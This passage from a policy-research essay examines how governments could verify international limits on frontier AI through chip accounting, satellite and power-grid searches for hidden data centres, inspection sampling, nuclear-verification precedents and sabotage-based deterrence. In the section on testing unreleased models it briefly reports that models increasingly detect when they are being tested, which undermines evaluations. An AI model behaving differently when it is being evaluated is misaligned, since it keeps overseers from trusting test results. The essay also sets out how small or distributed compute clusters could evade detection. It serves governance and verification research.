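But a million chips would be more than enough to train a frontier model. If they were all H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 30 times California's threshold for such a model.

The limit is also uncertain, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Epoch's count of chips made were 5% too low, there would be another million chips to find. Sales records can also mislead, because the recorded buyer of a chip may not be the one using it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smugglers have probably taken enough chips into China to seriously undermine American export controls.

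Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch's map of data centres covers only about 15% of the chips, or roughly three million, though the other 85% are not necessarily secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates the figure to November 2025 and quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of computing power. FAS notes that no single public database lists where data centres are. The limit of a million chips holds only if the known owners account honestly for the 15.7 million.

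Governments working together could probably do better than Epoch. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that under this deal the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate from the same group. If China started competently diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or 20,000 to 280,000 of today's chips, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. These numbers are informed guesses, and the group says its members had different intuitions about them.

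### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international limits on AI through control of chips. They argue that any such agreement has to solve three problems:

- preventing monitored sites from breaking the rules
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites
- finding existing chips at sites that nobody has declared

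Koopmanschap and Barten then ask what happens as a violation requires less compute. Inspectors can still monitor each chip they know about and, as a last resort, cut the power. They can also track new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Finding undeclared sites gets much harder, because smaller sites leave fainter traces and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

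If tracking new chips works, inspectors need to find hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. But a site that was too small to matter then could become dangerous later without adding chips, as algorithms become more efficient. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and how long they would take to match that model two years later if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year. The figures are for H100s at 40% utilisation.

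| Size of site | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to match that model two years later | Could outsiders find it, if nobody were hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 1 day | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 months | 8 days | Mostly |
| 1,000 H100s | 8 years | 81 days | Much less often |
| 100 H100s | 80 years | 2.2 years | Rarely from its appearance |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

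### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

Researchers have begun to repeat the claim that satellites can find any data centre above about 10 MW. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes the claim from Koopmanschap and Barten, who take it from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images.

By their account, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so its results are as consistent with a detection limit of 4 MW as with one of 10 MW.

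Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in an image. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give analysts about 59,000 buildings to check. Epoch's warning about sites below 100 MW is probably a better guide to what a small team can find, because Epoch's searches usually start from news reports, rumours and existing databases.

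Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a detection limit near 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centres can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. A row of towers looks odd beside such a small building, since only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

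Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single study. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

Even if the limit is right, the amount of computing power it allows will grow every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could do 2.6 times as much computing after two years and look much the same from above.

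### Looking for 16 chips on the power grid

Small sites matter because a developer can split a training run among several of them, with each site training its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanging updates with the others. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, would therefore require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Parshall's study, published in November 2026, examines whether electricity records could reveal clusters that small.

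In arms control, completeness means that everything relevant has been declared, and correctness means that declared items are used as declared. Parshall deals only with completeness.

The first step is to estimate the load. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.28 kW per chip. Training jobs use about 80% of that, so each chip and its share of the server need about 1 kW. Cooling adds another 30% to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%:

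load = 16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

That is about as much as 20 average American homes use. The load would be 21 kW with the lowest figure for cooling and 34 kW with the highest.

About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, so size alone would not identify the cluster. But most businesses use much less power when they are closed, while a training cluster runs day and night. Engineers measure this with the load factor:

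load factor = average load / peak load

A cluster has a load factor close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business. Parshall found that only six of 796 metered buildings using more than 50 kW on average had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of the national building stock, the share was about 500 times smaller. These results don't establish how many buildings a national search would wrongly flag. The number would be about 7,100 if the measured share held for all 943,000 buildings, but about 14 if the model is right.

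#### Tests on real meters

Parshall next checked whether meters are precise enough, using recordings from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Two Caltech meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. The meters could easily register a 26 kW change, but it could be hard to recognise because so much other equipment on the campus switched on and off. On a line carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW.

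Subtracting the readings of the individual buildings from the total removes much of this variation. After this subtraction at Caltech, a 26 kW change was five to seven times the typical remaining noise, but only slightly larger than the biggest jumps on an ordinary day. Nobody has tried this on a power company's line, which may serve more than a thousand customers.

Neither site had a hidden cluster, so Parshall simulated one by scaling up power records from real training jobs to the full 26 kW load and adding them to the Caltech recordings. At a building's main meter, a program detected the cluster switching on in at least 98% of trials, with no more than 2.5 false alarms a week. At a meter covering a section of the campus that used almost five times as much power, it detected the cluster in at most 24% of trials, and in none during winter. At the main supply to the campus, it did no better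 than chance. A power company would therefore do best to look at its customers' own meters. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record usage at least hourly.

#### What power companies already find

Power companies already find smaller loads than this. Sacramento's municipal utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of the cluster's load, and gave lists of them to the police, who were looking for cannabis growers. A civil liberties group sued. A utility in Washington State looked for sustained jumps in electricity use and found people mining cryptocurrency at home. Malaysia's national power company used smart meters to detect 5,133 thefts of electricity between 2021 and 2025.

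The closest match to searching for undeclared computing capacity is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police seizures that there were some 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kW each. BC Hydro, the provincial power company, compared the electricity it supplied to each area with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

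This is good evidence that a power company can find thousands of small hidden loads if it tries. But BC Hydro was looking for electricity that nobody had paid for, and a cluster whose owner pays the bill would not create the same discrepancy.

### How many inspections would it take?

A small cluster is much harder to notice if it shares a meter with a larger user. Parshall assumes a cluster would escape notice if the customer's ordinary load were at least five times the cluster's. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them.

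If H sites could hold a cluster, k of them do, and inspectors visit n, then

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − k/H)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3 × H/k. Doing 10²⁶ operations within two years would take about 131 clusters of 16 chips, so inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits in that time. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

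| Size of training run | Clusters of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Inspectors need more visits to find a smaller training run because it uses fewer clusters. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, finding a run that produces the same capability would take about nine times as many visits after 15 months.

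These numbers are probably too low, because they assume that every visit to the right site finds the cluster and that power records catch every cluster at a customer too small to mask it. Parshall tested the second assumption with a very simple method, which flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least a fifth and stayed up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of clusters at customers who used between one and five times as much power as the cluster. If that method were the only one available and visits succeeded only half the time, inspectors would need about four times as many visits, or about 96,000 a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Better methods should miss fewer clusters, but nobody has measured how many.

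A 95% chance of detection may not deter everybody either. In Parshall's formula, a rational evader goes ahead if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of detection is therefore enough only if the evader values success less than 19 times as much as it fears the penalty. A government that expects a decisive advantage from a powerful model might value success more than that.

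#### What was measured and what was modelled

| Part of the study | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| A load of 26 kW | Measurements of servers, plus an assumption about cooling |
| How unusual a constant load is | 796 real meters and a model of American buildings, which disagree widely |
| Noticing a cluster switch on | Real meter recordings, with the cluster added by computer |
| Finding loads of similar size | Real cases involving cannabis and cryptocurrency |
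| Number of sites that could mask a cluster | Estimates from national surveys |
| Number of inspections | Calculation from the estimated sites and a simulated training run |

The first four rows are fairly strong evidence that a utility could find a 16-chip cluster that has its own meter. The inspection numbers are much less certain. Parshall also discloses that AI wrote the appendices, which contain most of the measurements, so other researchers should repeat those measurements before anyone designs an inspection system around them.

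Parshall leaves out off-grid power, so the results don't apply to sites that generate their own electricity. The study also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity records. That is reasonable for a government looking for undeclared private sites in its own country, but not for a foreign agency that has to rely on records from the government it suspects.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a large underwater data centre would be feasible but costly, and that outsiders would have the best chance of detecting one by combining several methods.

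### How undeclared nuclear plants came to light

Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble with undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that early IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. However, in every case outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) likewise finds that inspectors can verify declared stocks with high confidence, but that undeclared ones are harder to deal with.

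Human sources have often provided the decisive information. An exile group identified Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, a defector described Iraq's enrichment programme, and photographs taken inside the Syrian building showed that it held a reactor. The National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material, and note that senior officials defected even from Iraq and North Korea, both very secretive states.

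We can't estimate from these cases how often human sources succeed, because we don't know about the sites that nobody revealed. Their information can also come late. The technician Mordechai Vanunu publicly described Israel's nuclear weapons work in 1986, when Israel had probably had weapons for almost 20 years.

#### Would somebody talk?

The more people know about a secret site, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each of n people independently has a chance p of doing so, then

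chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows about the site has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. Over two years, the chance of at least one report is 33% if 20 people know and 98% if 200 do. In reality the chances are not independent, because people at one site share loyalties and fear the same punishments. A government that chooses its staff carefully could lower everyone's chance of reporting at once.

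Human sources therefore work best for large projects, which are also the easiest to find by satellite. Splitting a project among many small sites might not reduce the number of people who know about it. Parshall estimates that 130 clusters would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret if several detection methods were in use. MIRI has an interest in this conclusion, because its proposed agreement would be hard to defend without it. The argument is more convincing for a private group in an open country than for a state that controls its own police and power companies.

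*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites and with supplier records, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. But it predicts that a well-hidden site with good security would still be hard to detect.

Outsiders also have to deal with false reports. The exile group that was right about Natanz was unreliable about a later site in Tehran, and rewards for information about hidden data centres would probably attract more false claims. A tip is much more useful if inspectors can check it against something the informant could not have influenced, such as the building's electricity use over the previous two years.

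Late detection is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Inspectors who find an enrichment plant late can still look for the uranium it made, which must be stored somewhere. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in ten months, and inspectors who arrived after that might find all the chips but not every copy of the trained model.

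## What a verification regime would have to establish

Governments could also agree on limits to AI and let one another check that they are keeping to them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that outsiders could verify and audit such limits. The main argument for optimism comes from nuclear weapons:

1. Governments and inspectors have successfully verified nuclear agreements.
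2. They succeeded because a bomb needs material that is scarce, physical and slow to make.
3. The chips that train advanced AI are like that material.
4. Governments could therefore verify limits on AI.

The nuclear record is good, though it rests on few tests. The comparison with chips is weaker, and it gets weaker every year.

### The nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews three kinds of agreement. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, found no known major failure in the strongest system of checks for each:

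| Agreements | Strongest system of checks | What it has detected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA inspections of declared sites, plus access to suspected ones | Undeclared nuclear work in Iran |
| Limits on American and Russian missiles | Exchanges of data, satellites, and a yearly quota of 10 to 28 inspections | A banned missile that the United States accused Russia of developing |
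| Bans on nuclear tests | A planned network of 300 sensor stations, most of it working | All six known North Korean tests |

North Korea has not signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, so its tests did not violate the treaty, but detecting them showed that the sensors work.

Weaker verification systems failed repeatedly. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons at secret sites while bound by the IAEA's original agreements, and inspectors, who mainly checked declared sites, did not notice. Part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to the ones they visited. After 1991 the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared locations, but many states have still not accepted it.

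Few states have attempted violations under the stronger systems. Baker counts Iran as the only state known to have pursued a weapon with the Additional Protocol in force. If a system detects each violation with probability d, its chance of a perfect record after k attempts is dᵏ, so a system that catches only half of all violations would still have a perfect record half the time after one attempt and one time in eight after three. The small number of attempts may itself be a success, if governments held back because they expected to be caught.

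Nobody can count the violations that stayed secret. Baker thinks there are few, because a nuclear weapon deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and because new governments often reveal what old ones hid. The deterrence argument applies less well to AI. A state could use a secret model to break into computer networks or speed up its own research, and it would gain more if its rivals did not know the model existed.

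### Why nuclear verification worked

Scarce material and slow production explain much of the IAEA's success at declared sites. Inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium there, usually every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, so that they would notice any missing before the state could finish a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under an IAEA safeguards agreement, though Iraq was preparing to do so when the 1991 Gulf War began.

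American and Russian inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large, and sensors detect nuclear tests because explosions shake the ground. The IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared plants, since it has no equally thorough method of its own. It can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear activity.

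Nuclear verification also needed governments to let inspectors in. Early negotiators regarded short-notice inspections as an unacceptable violation of sovereignty, a view many people dropped only after Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered. Without such access, even large weapons can be hard to verify. A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia had no inspections of its own, and American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russia's compliance with it once the inspections under an older treaty ended.

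### Are chips like fissile material?

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors could count new chips as they leave a few factories. Chips resemble fissile material in this one useful way.

The resemblance is weaker once the chips are in use, because the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability is falling fast. Epoch estimates that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. To complete the computing in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s today and about 900 in two years. The same trend in nuclear weapons would reduce the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 to 0.7 kg over two years.

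After a little over four years, 16 H100s would be enough, and MIRI's draft agreement requires registration only of larger clusters. This projection probably exaggerates the problem, because the trend may slow and some new methods work well only in large training runs. At the slower estimate of 2.8-fold a year, a developer would still need about 4,100 H100s after two years.

Chips also have many more ordinary uses than weapon-grade uranium. An inspector who finds weapon-grade uranium at a power plant has good reason to be suspicious, but a developer can use the same chip to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a dangerous model in the afternoon. Inspectors therefore have to find out how developers are using the chips as well as where the chips are.

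Baker's conclusion is more limited than the argument from nuclear weapons, because it covers only training that uses large numbers of specialised chips and it depends on preparation. Researchers would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up an initial system that they could strengthen later. Baker thinks the main problems would then be no harder than ones that nuclear negotiators solved. This claim is plausible for the largest training runs over the next few years.

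### Six requirements

Suppose a government wants to be confident that a rival is not secretly automating AI research. The rival could train a model at an undeclared site or run undeclared work at a declared site. It could already have an unreleased dangerous model. It could also discover a method that makes a permitted amount of computing power dangerous.

Inspectors would need to rule out all four. To do that, they would need complete and correct information, and they would have to test unreleased models and oversee research. They would also have to work fast enough for other governments to respond, and protect the rival's secrets, since it would not let them in otherwise.

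Three surveys list ways to do this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers how to locate chips, limit training runs and check evaluations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues, combines methods into six layers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 mechanisms for overseeing research. Many of the methods they describe do not exist yet:

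| Requirement | Available now | Experimental or partly ready | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Inspections, intelligence, whistleblower programmes | Searches of electricity records | Chips that prove where they are |
| Correctness | Site visits and company records | Sensors that infer a chip's work from its electric current | Repeating samples of the work on a cluster both sides trust |
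| Unreleased models | Evaluations that a developer permits | Chips that run a test without exposing the model | Tests that can rule out an ability |
| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, signed statements from staff | AI tools that review code, built to find bugs | Checking every large training run for new methods |
| Protection of secrets | Escorts, covers and other nuclear precautions | Small trials of checks that reveal very little | Doing this reliably against a hostile state |

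*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two countries' options, also finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### Accounting for chips and their time

Scher and Thiergart prefer to check for completeness by tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the existing chips, install cameras to make sure none left, and follow new ones from the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something governments could do now, though it takes a lot of labour. Chips could later report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. This would require better security, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

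To check correctness, inspectors add up the time all the chips at a site could have run, subtract the time used by work they have verified, and ask whether the remaining time is enough for a violation.

A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time, the other 5% is enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so they can rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, then two years later the same 5% would be enough to train 22 models as capable as the one that run would have produced. Inspectors would then have to account for about 99.8% of the chips' time to rule out even one.

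The owner could also make declared work look slower than it is. If it claims 30% utilisation for jobs that run at 40%, it can finish them in three quarters of the stated time and use the rest for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each job could run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem.

Researchers have suggested several ways to catch such cheating:

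- Inspectors could repeat random parts of a declared training run and check that they get the same result. They would need a computing cluster that both countries trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".
- A device on the network could record the data passing in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design, but does not try to deal with undeclared chips.
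- Sensors could measure electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this for Nvidia's H200 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect such measurements to be difficult to rely on when a state is trying to fool them.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still send text to users, but it could not exchange the much larger updates that chips need to train a model together.

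Scher and Thiergart consider the connection limits especially promising, because they would need only small changes to existing technology.

Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features inside chips, network taps, electrical and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. If each independently caught half of all violations, the six together would miss only one in 64. However, violators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three that rely on people would together miss one violation in eight, and could easily miss more, because a loyal and disciplined workforce would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

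### Testing models and overseeing research

Inspectors who want to test an unreleased model must get the right model, keep it secure and use tests that work. Some Nvidia chips can already run code that both parties have approved while keeping each party's secrets from the other. This could let inspectors confirm they are testing the same model the developer uses, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

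Even with good security, the tests would be unreliable. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Even METR, with the access Anthropic gave it, relied on the company's records of its unreleased models. An agreement could instead use tests as an alarm, though only for models that inspectors know about. If all sides have stopped improving their models, scores should stop rising, so an unexplained increase would justify an investigation.

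Research is harder to oversee than large training runs because it can use very little computing power. Scher cites a study that found researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. However, researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and these experiments are easier to detect.

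A secret research group might need a large data centre to use its discoveries. Inspectors could therefore review the code for every large training run at monitored sites and look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. The group could avoid this check only by training its model in secret too.

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. An agreement could place full-time auditors in AI companies, as the United States has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. It could also pay whistleblowers. An American programme for financial crime gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

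These methods would work less well if AI systems took over the research. A project with few staff has few potential whistleblowers and few people for inspectors to interview. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem because a developer with sufficiently capable models would need only computing power. An agreement would be easier to verify if it began before research was automated.

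Governments could also abuse oversight of research to suppress legitimate work or persecute opponents. This risk is small for whistleblower programmes and much larger for software that records everything researchers do on their computers.

### Protecting secrets

Fear of espionage has limited nuclear agreements before. Daley (*Proving the Negative*, 2026) writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also have spied. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

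Daley argues that better technology could make this conflict worse for AI. Records of chip use could reveal how often a developer runs experiments or how quickly a state could assemble a large cluster. A government that fears revealing this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and gives the rival's sceptics a reason to demand more access. AI tools that help inspectors detect violations also help them work out secrets from the same data, perhaps years later.

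Nuclear inspectors have found practical ways to protect secrets. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. Important AI secrets may be harder to protect, because an inspector could remember a short description of a new training method. Daley describes a technique for measuring and reducing what a check reveals. It has worked on six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work for a whole agreement between hostile states.

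### Detecting a violation in time

A verification system is useful as a warning only if

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time to the threshold

If inspectors visit every three months and need another month to confirm a violation, and governments then take two months to respond, the process could take six months. In the earlier example of a threshold 10 points above the best public model, a developer moving at the ordinary pace would reach the threshold in 8.6 months, which would leave enough time. At twice that pace and with a 5-point internal lead, the developer would reach it in only 2.1 months.

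Detecting a secret training run after somebody has copied the model comes too late to prevent the most important step. Daley therefore recommends continuous checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties the parties agree on in advance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, specifies no penalties. The IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations, and governments decide what to do.

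### Warning, limits and sabotage

How certain outsiders must be depends on what they plan to do with the information. Three aims have quite different requirements:

| Aim | What a government needs to know | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual warning | Whether a rival has begun a large training run | Less time to prepare | An unnecessary question or inspection |
| A limit on capability | Whether anyone has passed the limit, even in secret | A rival gains a lead over those who complied | A dispute that could end the agreement |
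| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Whether a rival is about to gain a decisive lead | The rival gains it | An unjustified attack |

**Mutual warning** needs the least certainty. In Daley's version, the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them, but both could keep developing AI. Inspectors could tolerate some errors because neither side would have given up much. However, a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

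The United States and China took a small step in this direction at a summit in September 2026, where they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents, so it would not reveal a secret training run.

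Weak agreements can lead to stronger ones. The first American and Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national intelligence for verification. The two countries accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range ones in 1991. It took 15 years to get from the first limits to the first agreed inspections, and AI developers could pass several capability thresholds in that time.

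**A limit on capability** needs much more certainty, because a country that complies gives up progress that its rival might secretly make. It gains from the agreement only if

chance that a rival cheats undetected × loss if it does < benefit of the agreement

If the loss from cheating that isn't caught in time would be 20 times the benefit of an agreement, the chance of such cheating must be below 5%. If there is a 30% chance that the rival tries to cheat, inspectors must detect at least 83% of attempts early enough to respond. They would need to meet all six requirements.

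The parties would also have to choose the right limit. Inspectors might prove that every model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, but a developer could still make a model more dangerous by letting it reason for longer when people use it.

**Deterrence by threatened sabotage** does not require an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this proposal, if a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to discourage states from trying.

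A government that attacks because of a false alarm could start a war. If 10% of the projects it watches are attempts at dominance, and its intelligence has the same error rates as the earlier screening example, half of its alarms will be false. That rate might be acceptable for a warning agreement, where an alarm leads to questions, but it would be far too high for missile strikes.

### The observability objection

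MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the assumption behind such threats: rivals must be able to see progress reach some level and stop it in time. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out Arnold's four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials.
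- A breakthrough could happen too quickly for rivals to notice and respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, and could itself increase tension.

Arnold worries most that governments, when unsure, might attack early, each fearing that waiting would let the other win or that the other was about to attack first.

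Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, and that states unable to see their rivals' progress will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the risk by encouraging states to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, begin with milder forms of sabotage, and share more information. They also think states are unlikely to accept inspections without strong pressure, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

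They also argue that the limits can be somewhat vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. Their clearest example of an intolerable project is a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They expect such a project to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act.

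This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM creates the observability problem, but a weaker one to the claim that poor observation would stop deterrence from working. The United States would know at once if its power grid failed, but it might not know for months that a Chinese developer had automated its research. METR, working inside Anthropic, could not say with much confidence how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less evidence, though it might not need such precision to recognise a project with almost no human researchers.

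Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI developers more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because security at American AI companies is poor and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. If so, the United States would have weaker evidence than China when deciding whether to attack.
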